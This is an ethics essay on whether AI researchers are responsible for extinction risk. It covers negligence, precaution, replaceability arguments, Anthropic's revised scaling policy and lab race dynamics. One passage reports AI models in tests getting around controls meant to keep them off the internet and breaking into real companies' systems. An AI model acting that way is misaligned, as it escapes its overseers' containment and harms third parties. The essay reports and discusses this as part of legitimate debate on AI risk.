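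He then asked what would happen if everyone followed the rule that tempted him, that inventing AI tools is fine as long as the use looks low-risk and the benefit looks high. He expected this to destroy jobs at an unprecedented rate. The opposite rule, never to invent anything that displaces workers, would have ruled out the steam engine. Every compromise he could think of required "clairvoyance" to apply. He gave up on finding a general rule and made a set of commitments instead.

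He would publish an AI system only if he thought it likely to benefit society significantly, and he would avoid hype when he did. He would not work on anything that was likely to displace many jobs directly, could be turned directly into a weapon, or could cause a disastrous accident. He accepted that this ruled out self-driving cars for the time being, even though many people die on the roads, because the cars might quickly displace 2 to 3 per cent of American workers. He also promised to give the public some say before he released his first AI project, and to withdraw it if they decided against it.

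One objection to Matuschak's limits is that delaying self-driving cars could cause deaths the cars would have prevented, and those victims are harder to picture than drivers who lose their jobs. Another is that he alone decides what counts as a significant benefit. But he knew that motivated reasoning was a danger, and he published his limits before he had a finished product to defend. Joy had promised to stop if he ever came to believe that his work was making the world more dangerous, but only Joy could have known when he did. If Matuschak took a job on self-driving cars, anyone who had read his essay could ask him what had changed.

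## Foresight: what a toolmaker could have known

Blame depends on what people knew, or could have found out, when they did the work. A scientist who publishes a recipe for a deadly pathogen can hardly claim to be surprised when someone misuses it. The inventors of backpropagation could claim to be surprised by superintelligence, and most people would believe them, even though their method is now used to train every large language model.

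### Recklessness and negligence

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, Heather Douglas (2003) borrows Joel Feinberg's definitions of recklessness and negligence. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one without noticing it when they should have. Her example is a landowner who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer. He is negligent if he never thinks about how to control the fire, and reckless if he sees the danger and goes ahead because he doesn't care. Either way, he is to blame if the fire reaches his neighbours, even though he only meant to clear a field.

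Some risks are reasonable. A driver who speeds through a city with a badly injured passenger may be justified in endangering other people, but a driver who does it for fun is not.

People usually judge what someone should have noticed by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Heather Douglas thinks this may be easier to answer for scientists than for most people, because they work in close communities and constantly discuss what their results might lead to. We can judge what a scientist should have thought of by looking at what colleagues were saying.

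This works less well when a whole field has the same blind spot. If the people who worry most about a technology avoid working on it, those who remain will reassure each other, and their conversations will set too low a standard. A reasonable researcher therefore also has to listen to informed people outside the field.

### Why scientists get no exemption

Some scientists have claimed to be exceptions. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote in 1947 that "artificial limitations of tools or subject matter are unthinkable". On this view, knowledge is so valuable that scientists can leave its consequences to politicians and ethicists.

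Heather Douglas accepts that a job can release people from ordinary duties. A defence lawyer, for example, doesn't have to report a client's past crimes. But this works only because other people in the legal system have the job of uncovering those crimes, and nobody has the corresponding job in science. Gaining knowledge also doesn't justify every harm. No decent society allows chemicals to be tested on children, even though that would be a very effective way to learn how toxic the chemicals are.

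If a society appointed people to worry about consequences on scientists' behalf, those overseers would have to follow the work at every stage and have the power to change it. Many of the choices that matter are made during a project, when a scientist adjusts a method or interprets an odd result, and they may never appear in the published paper. An ethics board that approves a plan once would miss them. But under such close oversight, scientists would no longer be running their own research, so they can either think about the consequences themselves or give up their autonomy to someone who will. Her best example is the physicist Hans Bethe. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, there was a worry that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Bethe investigated and concluded that this was impossible, which hardly anyone outside the project could have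 done.

This is a convincing reply to scientists who want both freedom and an exemption, but it's a weaker argument for leaving them free. Scientists would see losing their autonomy as a serious loss, yet the public might gladly see AI researchers lose it if the danger is extinction.

In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas examined the idea that scientists could seek knowledge while others take care of its uses. He thought this was the most promising argument for an exemption, but that it supported only a very weak one, with little practical importance.

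Heather Douglas thinks the vast majority of research should continue, though perhaps with more care. Forbidding a line of inquiry is hard to justify, partly because nobody can be sure what discoveries it will lead to.

Scientists can also use that uncertainty to argue that they aren't negligent when they fail to predict where basic research will lead. Forge, whose strict rules for dual-use work appeared earlier, replies in Rappert and Selgelid's collection that only some research is unpredictable. Forge argues that defence departments would not spend so much on science if they had no idea what they were buying. Grant applicants already describe the good results they expect, and Forge sees no reason why they couldn't describe the bad ones too.

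He is right about most well-funded research. A company that publishes a target date for an automated AI researcher can't claim that nobody knows where its work is heading. But harms are often harder to foresee than benefits, because scientists are working toward the benefits, while the harms may depend on strangers or accidents. The objection is strongest for work whose important uses are decades away.

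### The same work in 1986, 1998 and 2026

In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published a paper on backpropagation that described a network that had learned the family relationships of 24 people in two invented families. The fear that machines might escape human control was already old. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good had predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. But to connect that fear with a program that learned family trees, a researcher would have had to foresee decades of cheaper chips, an internet full of text to learn from, and the success of much the same method in networks billions of times larger. Many computer scientists doubted that neural networks would ever be of much use.

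The three were neither reckless nor negligent. Hinton now worries about what he helped build, but evidence that arrived decades later can't make him negligent in 1986.

Joy's position in the autumn of 1998 was less comfortable because Kurzweil had warned him directly, although Joy's own forecast for computer chips still made thinking machines seem remote. A reasonable person in his place would have looked into the warning, and Joy did. He easily meets that standard, since his own work had little to do with AI in particular.

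People who were improving neural networks at the time are a closer comparison. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues described networks, trained by backpropagation, that read handwritten digits on cheques. They weren't negligent either, because a cheque reader was nowhere near a superintelligence, as most experts agreed. But that excuse was getting weaker, and a researcher who had heard Kurzweil's argument and refused to think about it would have been slightly negligent, even if an hour's thought would have been reassuring.

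A pretraining researcher in 2026 still uses backpropagation to reduce a network's errors, but the evidence is very different. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports that in July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. It first described these mainly as its own operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

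Warnings also come from inside the labs. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest at the danger of the technology. Afterward, in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly backed Coxon's warning that it might wipe out humanity. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," Hubinger wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He was talking about future systems and called the current risks low, according to Maxwell's (2026) *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*.

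Nobody doing pretraining at a frontier lab can now claim not to have noticed the danger, so the question is whether their work is reckless. It may not be if they can point to benefits large enough to justify the risk, or to evidence that their lab makes a disaster less likely. But someone is reckless if they share Hubinger's view of the danger and carry on mainly because the problems are fascinating and the pay is good. The same person doing similar work in 1986 would have done nothing wrong.

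### How good the estimates are

Hubinger's figure is his own, not his employer's. He probably knows more than most people about how well anyone can control these systems. But people who choose a career in alignment, as he did, are presumably more worried than average to begin with.

Axios notes that critics suspect the labs of hyping the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour the leading companies. That doesn't fit Hubinger's post well, because he also said that his company lacked a plan. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If he is right, the people with the most to gain from Anthropic's success tend to be more worried about the danger than their colleagues.

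The best-known attempt to survey the whole field dates from 2023. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* reports that more than 2,500 AI experts took part. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI causes an extinction-level event, and a tenth of them put it at 25 per cent or higher. The survey is now mostly of historical interest, because AI agents could do very little research in 2023. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited replied, and experts in building AI may be poor at predicting its effects on civilisation.

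Still, the survey is useful evidence about negligence. The experts who met at MIT in 2000 rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero. By 2023 a typical survey respondent thought extinction was unlikely but possible. After that, an AI researcher who had never considered extinction was overlooking a risk that many colleagues had noticed.

Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objects to such numbers altogether in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). Gold points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Yet most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case in 2024. People who forecast extinction by AI have neither comparable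 past cases to count, as insurers do with car crashes, nor an accepted theory to calculate from, as astronomers do with asteroids.

They are right that the figures are imprecise, and it would be hard to explain why Hubinger's number should be 10 per cent and not 3 or 30. But this doesn't show that the risk is small. The landowner can't excuse himself by saying nobody had calculated the odds of the fire spreading. He only had to see that it might spread and that he could have taken precautions.

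The security experts Hall interviewed prefer to start from what has already happened. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, says the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". He won't predict the future, and he admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work, but he thinks better security may be a more attainable place to begin. But Nidhi Aggarwal, of the security company HackerOne, expects that thousands of capable agents working together would eventually find a way past the defences.

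Dinaburg's advice is sensible for a lab that wants to contain the models it has. It's less useful to a pretraining researcher, because keeping today's agents out of other people's computers doesn't show that anyone could contain the more capable agents the research is meant to produce.

### Counting expected lives

If the probability is uncertain, a toolmaker could use the best available estimate. In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's collection, Thomas Douglas imagines a scientist who is deciding whether to look for a way to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. If she goes ahead, the knowledge has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5 per cent chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000. The two are independent, so there are four possible results. The expected value is the sum of each result's value multiplied by its probability.

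| Result | Net lives saved | Probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 5,000 | 47.5% | +2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | −100,000 | 2.5% | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | −95,000 | 2.5% | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0 | 47.5% | 0 |
| Total | | | −2,500 |

At a 5 per cent chance of an attack, the project has a lower expected value than doing nothing, which is zero, so she should leave the virus alone. If the chance were 2 per cent, the project would save 500 lives on balance. In practice, nobody could tell those two chances apart.

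Thomas Douglas acknowledges this, and treats expected value as a starting point from which people may depart for good reasons. He suggests, for example, that if people are known to underestimate extreme disasters, they could deliberately give such disasters extra weight. A committee might also calculate expected value better than a busy scientist, who could then follow simple rules.

By the same calculation, a 5 per cent chance that AI kills 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of 410 million lives. If one pretraining method is responsible for a ten-thousandth of the danger, its share is 41,000 expected deaths. If it is also responsible for a ten-thousandth of the benefits, the fraction cancels out, and the method is worth having only if AI as a whole can be expected to save more than 410 million lives. Researchers therefore cannot justify their work by pointing out how little they contribute,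 even though each is responsible for only a tiny share of the loss.

The answer depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of extinction. If it is 10 per cent, AI has to save 820 million lives to break even, and if it is one in ten thousand, 820,000 would be enough. The method also treats a gamble with the whole species like any other gamble. Suppose that AI has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and otherwise saves 450 million lives. The expected gain is 427.5 million lives and the expected loss is 410 million, so by this method humanity should go ahead. Many people would refuse even if they accepted the arithmetic. Thomas Douglas mentions this sort of risk aversion as a possible reason to reject the method, but he doesn't decide whether it is a good one.

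### Precaution

The precautionary principle is meant to guide action when there is no reliable estimate of the probability of harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarizes the basic idea as "better safe than sorry" and gives the example of asbestos. Regulators often disregarded such dangers because nobody had proved the link to disease, and by the time someone had, it was often too late.

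Steve Clarke, another contributor to Rappert and Selgelid, counts at least twenty versions of the precautionary principle and finds three very different ideas among them. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. A pretraining researcher who accepts this can keep working, but can't dismiss extinction just because it has never happened. The declaration doesn't specify, though, how much weight to give an uncertain harm.

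The Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity. Joy's argument likewise requires toolmakers to justify their work to everyone else. This is fair, since they know the most about the work and have chosen to do it. But nobody can prove that a future AI system will be safe, so too high a standard of proof would effectively ban the work.

The strongest version of the precautionary principle comes from a 1994 declaration by a European conference on the seas. Under this version, if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is reason to stop an activity, however great its benefits. Pretraining would have to end at once. Clarke objects that this version also rules out the alternatives. Suppose a country is running short of energy. Nuclear power might cause an accident, fossil fuels would make climate change worse, and persuading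 people to use less energy might cause unrest, so the principle forbids all three. Giving up AI research has risks too, including deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

People often miss this contradiction because they look at one danger at a time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Clarke cites an estimate that the extra driving caused 350 more road deaths by the end of the year, exceeding the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

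Defenders of the strong version can reply that it applies only to risks above some threshold. Clarke calls this a "Goldilocks strategy". If the threshold is too high, the principle doesn't cover dangers it was meant to prevent, and if it's too low, the contradiction returns. Usually nobody knows in advance where to set the threshold.

### Jonas and the worse forecast

The philosopher Hans Jonas offered a natural place for the threshold, the survival of humanity. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility* came out in German in 1979. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, quotes his rule of giving priority to "the Bad over the Good Prognosis". Jonas thought the existence of humanity comes first because without people there would be no responsibility in the world. He also wanted to preserve genuinely human life, so his rule applies as much to a future in which people live on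 as a superintelligence's pets as to extinction.

Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, held that people have a duty to seek knowledge that matches their power to act. This resembles the duty not to be negligent, but it becomes more demanding as technology becomes more powerful. Jonas also thought technology's effects would always reach further than anyone could predict, and he wanted fear to guide people where their predictions fell short. He called fear "an extremely useful first word" in ethics, though not the last. People know what they don't want sooner than what they want, he argued, so imagining a loss shows them what they value.

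Bertrand Guillaume's *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (2019) explains how Jonas's position differs from the ordinary precautionary principle. Regulators who follow that principle take provisional measures and adjust them as the science improves. Jonas didn't expect the uncertainty to go away, and he thought the mere possibility of catastrophe was enough reason for restraint. A lab that paused until it had done more safety research might therefore satisfy a cautious regulator but not Jonas.

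Jonas's rule permits ordinary risks, including some terrible ones, as long as they don't threaten humanity as a whole. But the mere possibility of such a threat is far too weak a reason to forbid something, because anyone with some imagination can tell a story in which the text editor vi leads to the end of the world. Clarke's contradiction also returns whenever either choice carries a danger of extinction. An engineered pandemic might kill everyone, and AI might help to prevent it. To choose between the danger from AI and the danger from a pandemic, people have to judge which is more likely, and Jonas wanted to avoid relying on such judgments.

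The rule works better if it applies only when well-informed people take seriously a credible account of how a tool could contribute to the end of humanity. This would exclude vi and the 1986 paper on backpropagation but include pretraining in 2026. Jonas has a good reason to give the worse forecast more weight in cases like pretraining, because if the danger is real and the researcher goes on, there may be nobody left to correct the mistake. If the researcher stops and the danger turns out to have been imaginary, some people may die for lack of a cure, but others can still take up the work.

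Some scholars have accused Jonas of favouring an ecological tyranny. Franzini Tibaldeo replies that Jonas raised the possibility only as something to avoid, but Guillaume thinks Jonas's rule is hard to combine with democratic procedures. These concerns matter less for a single toolmaker, who can apply the rule to their own work without forcing it on anyone.

Jonas also defended people whose warnings don't come true. They speak up to prevent the disaster, so it would be "the height of injustice" to laugh at them afterwards because things went well, as Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes him. This is fair to them, but when a disaster doesn't happen, it can be very hard to tell whether the warning prevented it or was never needed.

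## Replaceability: whether it matters that someone else would have done it

Toolmakers who foresee a danger can still say that stopping would change nothing. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself for his part in creating the technology with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (quoted in Prakash 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). Calling it an excuse suggests that he didn't find it entirely convincing.

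People who say this may be making any of three claims:

1. The tool would have existed anyway.
2. It would have existed just as soon.
3. The maker therefore did nothing wrong.

Hinton has a strong case that backpropagation would have existed without him, because other researchers had worked out versions of it before his 1986 paper. It is much harder to show that neural networks would have succeeded as early without him. He started working on them as a graduate student in 1972 and continued through long periods when most computer scientists thought they were a dead end. Few other people would have spent forty years on them. In 2013 Google paid $44 million for a company he had built with two of his students, which suggests that Google thought few people could do the work. Researchers whose labs pay them a fortune because they are so hard to replace can't plausibly argue that anybody would have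 done their job.

The maker of a tool may have done wrong even if someone else would have released it on the same day. Someone who pockets a wallet left on a train is a thief, even if the next passenger would have taken it. Or suppose a gunman shoots a man dead while a second gunman stands ready to fire if the first doesn't. If the second gunman's readiness excused the first, nobody would be to blame for the killing, since the first made no difference to whether the victim died and the second never fired.

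### The bandits and the beans

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit eats one villager's meal, so each has plainly harmed somebody. By the following week the bandits have moral doubts and change their method. Each bowl contains a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has done no harm, but the villagers are just as hungry as the week before.

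Glover answered that if it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. Each bandit is therefore responsible for a hundredth of a hundred lost lunches, or one lunch, the same as in the first raid.

Unlike hunger, extinction is all or nothing, but its probability can rise by small amounts. Each of the ten thousand toolmakers in the earlier example raises it slightly, just as taking one bean makes someone slightly hungrier, so no toolmaker can excuse the added risk by pointing out how small it is.

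The bean example doesn't settle cases where someone else would step in. A bandit who stays at home leaves every villager one bean better off, but if a spare bandit takes his place, the villagers gain nothing. Glover judged acts mainly by their consequences, and he allowed that "someone else would have done it" is sometimes a good excuse in cases like this. He also discussed Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's view that lies may come into the world, but not through him. To someone who cares only about consequences, that can look like a wish to keep one's hands clean without helping the villagers.

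### George the chemist

Bernard Williams, in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), defended people who care about what they themselves do. In his example, a chemist called George has just finished his doctorate. He is in poor health and can't find work, so his wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older colleague offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare, and the colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him. If he refuses, the colleague adds, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research more keenly.

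A utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, will tell George to take the job, because his family gains and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams objected to how the utilitarian reaches this answer. He never claimed that the answer itself was wrong, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), though many readers assume he thought so. George's opposition to these weapons is part of what his life is about, but the utilitarian treats it as one more wish to weigh against everyone else's. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant George's wholeness as a person with his own commitments, more than his honesty.

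Williams also rejected two easy ways for a utilitarian to agree with George. The first is to add George's future misery to the calculation, but if taking the job is right, his guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards and shouldn't count for much. The second is to say that his refusal would set an example. Williams thought George's position was too obscure for that, and that other chemists had probably already made up their minds. Williams's objection to the second argument is much weaker for famous toolmakers, because thousands of people hear about it when Hinton or the head of a frontier lab refuses to do something.

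The case for taking the job depends on George being bad at it, or at least unenthusiastic. If he did it as well as his rival would have, the weapons would be developed just as soon and only his family would gain. A pretraining researcher who works hard and well therefore can't use this argument unless she tells herself that she is slowing down the research her employer pays her to speed up.

Integrity helps explain why Joy resolved to stop even if no one else did. That could make sense even if his stopping changed nothing, because he would no longer be the one making the world more dangerous. But many toolmakers are committed most deeply to the research itself, and stopping may compromise their integrity more than continuing would. An appeal to integrity can therefore support either choice. It also becomes less persuasive as the stakes rise. If George's refusal meant that thousands more people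 would die, those people would have good reason to wish he had cared less about his own part in it.

### Acts that harm only together

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), gave a better reply to people who each use the others as an excuse. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong even if it makes nobody worse off by itself, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The group that does the harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently, so nobody can spread the blame by adding a bystander.

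If five AI labs are each about to build the same dangerous system, each can say that the other four would build it anyway, but the five together can't say that, because if they all stopped, nobody would build it.

It is less clear what one lab should do if it knows the other four will carry on. Parfit himself thought that people sometimes have to take account of what others will do. Suppose four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners, a fifth is ready to step in, and one of the four could leave and save ten other people on her own. She should go, because the miners will be saved either way, even though by staying she might claim a quarter of the credit, or twenty-five lives. If toolmakers discount their share of the harm because someone else would have caused it, they have to discount their share of the good for the same reason. If another lab would have discovered the same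 cure a month later, the first lab can take credit only for the lives the cure saves because it arrived a month earlier.

### What an hour is worth

Suppose someone else would have built the technology slightly later. The assumptions below are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the first three.

- Each extra month of preparation lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.
- The benefit accrues evenly over the month.
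- A researcher brings the technology forward by one hour.
- There are 8.2 billion people alive.

A month of thirty days has 720 hours, so losing one hour of preparation adds

0.001 ÷ 720 ≈ 0.0000014

to the risk, or about 1.4 in a million. Multiplied by 8.2 billion people, this is about 11,000 expected deaths. Even a minute would cost about 190.

One person could plausibly contribute an hour of progress. If ten thousand equally productive researchers produce a year of progress, each contributes about 53 minutes. If a lab could replace one of them with somebody 90 per cent as good, that researcher's real effect would be only about five minutes, but this still comes to about 1,000 expected deaths. Replaceability can therefore make a toolmaker's effect much smaller without making it negligible. The effect disappears only if the substitute is just as good and starts just as soon, and AI agents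 may increasingly meet both conditions.

The calculation leaves out the benefit of a good technology arriving sooner. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 6,800 an hour. If the technology immediately ended all death, getting it an hour sooner would save 6,800 lives, still fewer than the 11,000 saved by an hour of delay. The two numbers would be equal if a month of preparation lowered the risk by only 0.06 percentage points. A more realistic technology would prevent only some deaths and take years to do it, so delay would be worthwhile even if a month of preparation lowered the risk by less than that.

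The value of a delay depends largely on whether anybody uses the extra time to prepare. A month in which every lab only trains a larger model may not improve safety at all. Nor can each month of delay keep reducing the risk by the same amount for ever. If the total risk were 10 per cent, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points a month would eliminate it in a little over eight years. A month of preparation may also reduce the risk more when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous one. In that case, speeding up the technology by an hour in 1986 did much less harm than speeding it up by an hour now.

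### When holding back helps the careless

The researcher's effect can change sign if she works for the more careful of two labs. Suppose the risk of extinction is two percentage points higher if the careless lab finishes first, and that her leaving would make this one in a thousand more likely. By leaving, she adds

0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002

to the risk, which is 20 in a million, or 164,000 expected deaths. The hour she gives back to everyone saves only about 11,000. On these figures she should stay. She should stay even if her leaving made the careless lab just one in 14,000 more likely to win, since that is roughly where the two effects balance.

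But her work may frighten the careless lab into hurrying. If the competition brings the technology forward by a full day, the lost preparation adds 33 in a million to the risk, and she should leave after all. These figures are all plausible, but she can't observe any of them. She also has to judge how much safer her lab is than its rival, and it is flattering, and often profitable, to think the difference is large. If there is no difference, protecting the lead is no reason to stay.

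A researcher at the careless lab can't use this argument, because helping her employer both shortens the time for preparation and makes the wrong lab more likely to win.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Companies make the same argument about themselves, saying that a careful developer should stay at the front because the others will not stop. Anthropic at first rejected a version of this argument. In the first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing the development of more capable models whenever it could not put the required safeguards in place, and to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause. It wrote in a footnote that although other companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk, that did not make it acceptable for its own to do so, and that thinking otherwise could lead to a "race to the bottom". It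 allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic soon widened the exception. In the March 2025 edition, it still promised to pause training if its security was inadequate, but added that if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, it might lower its own, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is the usual excuse that someone else would do it anyway, expressed in terms of risk management. If it did lower them, Anthropic would admit how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

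On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company called the difficulty a "collective action problem". It argued that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The passage was still in version 3.4 in July 2026.

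In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results were weak evidence for persuading others to act. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to achieve the strongest protections alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

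Anthropic didn't lower its existing safeguards, and it retained two conditional promises to delay. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company can do that, so it isn't much of a safeguard.

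People still disagree about what the company had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause had been "not a core goal" of such policies, and that he had hoped they would lead to regulation. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance, like Odysseus tied to the mast. Judging by the 2023 text, the commenter has the better case, because Anthropic named the condition for a pause and the only competitor that would excuse it from pausing was one about to cause a catastrophe.

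Williams and Freund, two researchers at the institute GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought the collective action problem was real and had never expected Anthropic to pause in practice. The old pledge also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could be very expensive. They preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

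This is a fair defence of being honest about the policy, but it doesn't show that the policy is right.

### What every racer can say

The most obvious reply to Anthropic is that every lab in the race can make the same argument. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. Each company is part of the reason the other thinks it can't. Jacob Coxon, who did pretraining research at Anthropic until he resigned, described the company's thinking in The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026): "They believe no one else will act responsibly ..."

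If five labs each claim to be the most careful, at least four are wrong. If all five act on that claim, they create the race that each uses to justify taking part.

Still, the argument can be true for a careful lab even if careless labs use it too. To tell them apart, outsiders need evidence that a careless lab couldn't easily imitate, and the best evidence would be a willingness to give something up. A lead is useful for safety mainly if the leader eventually uses it to slow down. Anthropic has promised to do this when it is clearly ahead, which is more than the argument requires. But the promise holds only while the company itself judges that it has a significant lead, so in a close race it might never apply.

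Anthropic also made the excuse harder to use. When it justifies going ahead partly by the risk that others already pose, it has to compare itself with its competitors, explain what it has done to encourage regulation, and get approval from its board and an outside trust. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still mostly sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. They add that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should, by its own reasoning, push harder for regulation than it has.

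The argument also assumes that other labs would carry on unaffected if one company paused, but Anthropic's own history suggests that a company can influence its rivals. Within months of its first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed. Some of those policies may be weak, and companies will copy an easy commitment more readily than a demanding one. But if competitors follow Anthropic in raising standards, they may also follow it in lowering them. Williams and Freund fear that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

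### The prisoner's dilemma and assurance

The race argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In this problem from game theory, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table gives illustrative scores for one of two labs, where higher is better. The rival's scores follow the same pattern.

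| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs pause | 3 | 4 |
| This lab races, its rival pauses | 4 | 3 |
| Both labs race | 2 | 2 |
| This lab pauses, its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab that expects its rival to pause scores 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If it expects its rival to race, it scores 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. So both labs race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Trust doesn't help, because a lab that is certain its rival will pause still scores more by racing. They need a penalty for racing. If a government took more than one point from any lab that raced, both would pause.

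The assurance game differs only in that each lab prefers a joint pause to winning alone, as one would expect if it believes the winner might die too. A lab races only because it fears the other will, so good evidence that the other is pausing would be enough to make it pause. With the scores in the table, pausing is the better choice if a lab thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to pause. If pausing alone were a disaster, scoring −7 instead of 1, the lab would need to be more than 90 per cent sure. This is harder with more rivals, because five who are each independently 90 per cent likely to pause will all do so only 59 per cent of the time.

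Anthropic says it would delay if its competitors were equally careful, which would make it a player in the assurance game. Amodei was also among more than 1,000 technology workers who called in July for a coordinated slowdown. Other labs may prefer to win, and one such lab would spoil an agreement that relied on trust. Outsiders can't easily tell which game a lab is playing, because in both games it races and blames its rivals.

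In ordinary business, companies can get out of a prisoner's dilemma by dealing with each other repeatedly, since one that cheats this year can expect retaliation next year. This may work for routine safety measures on each new model, but it works badly for superintelligence, because the lab that builds it first may never face retaliation.

A pledge to pause could supply some of the missing assurance, but only if rivals believe it. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. February's change supports this objection and will make any lab's next such promise less credible. A conditional promise is easier to believe, since a lab that pauses only when the others do has less to lose by keeping its word. But if every lab waits for the others to go first, they can all keep their promises without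 anyone pausing. Someone outside the labs has to set a common date and check that they keep to it. Anthropic says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers.

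## The atomic scientists: who stopped, who went on and what they said later

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb did so because they feared Nazi Germany might build one first. AI labs give the same reason today, that someone more dangerous might get there first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb and would lose the war without one, yet nearly all the scientists kept working. People who worry about AI often treat this as the main precedent, but some of the scientists worked much more directly on the weapon than others, and later writers have misquoted several of their most famous remarks.

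### Szilard's idea

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin that spring, was crossing a London street in September 1933 when he saw how people might release the energy in atoms. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that newspapers had just reported a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea as moonshine. Szilard imagined an element whose atoms split when hit by a neutron, a particle found in atomic nuclei. If each split released two neutrons, those could split two more atoms, then four, then eight. About eighty doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

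Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in the spring of 1934. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the major cities of the world, and he didn't want the patent to become public. He could keep it secret only by giving it to the government, so he assigned it to the British Admiralty. He couldn't find an element that worked, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

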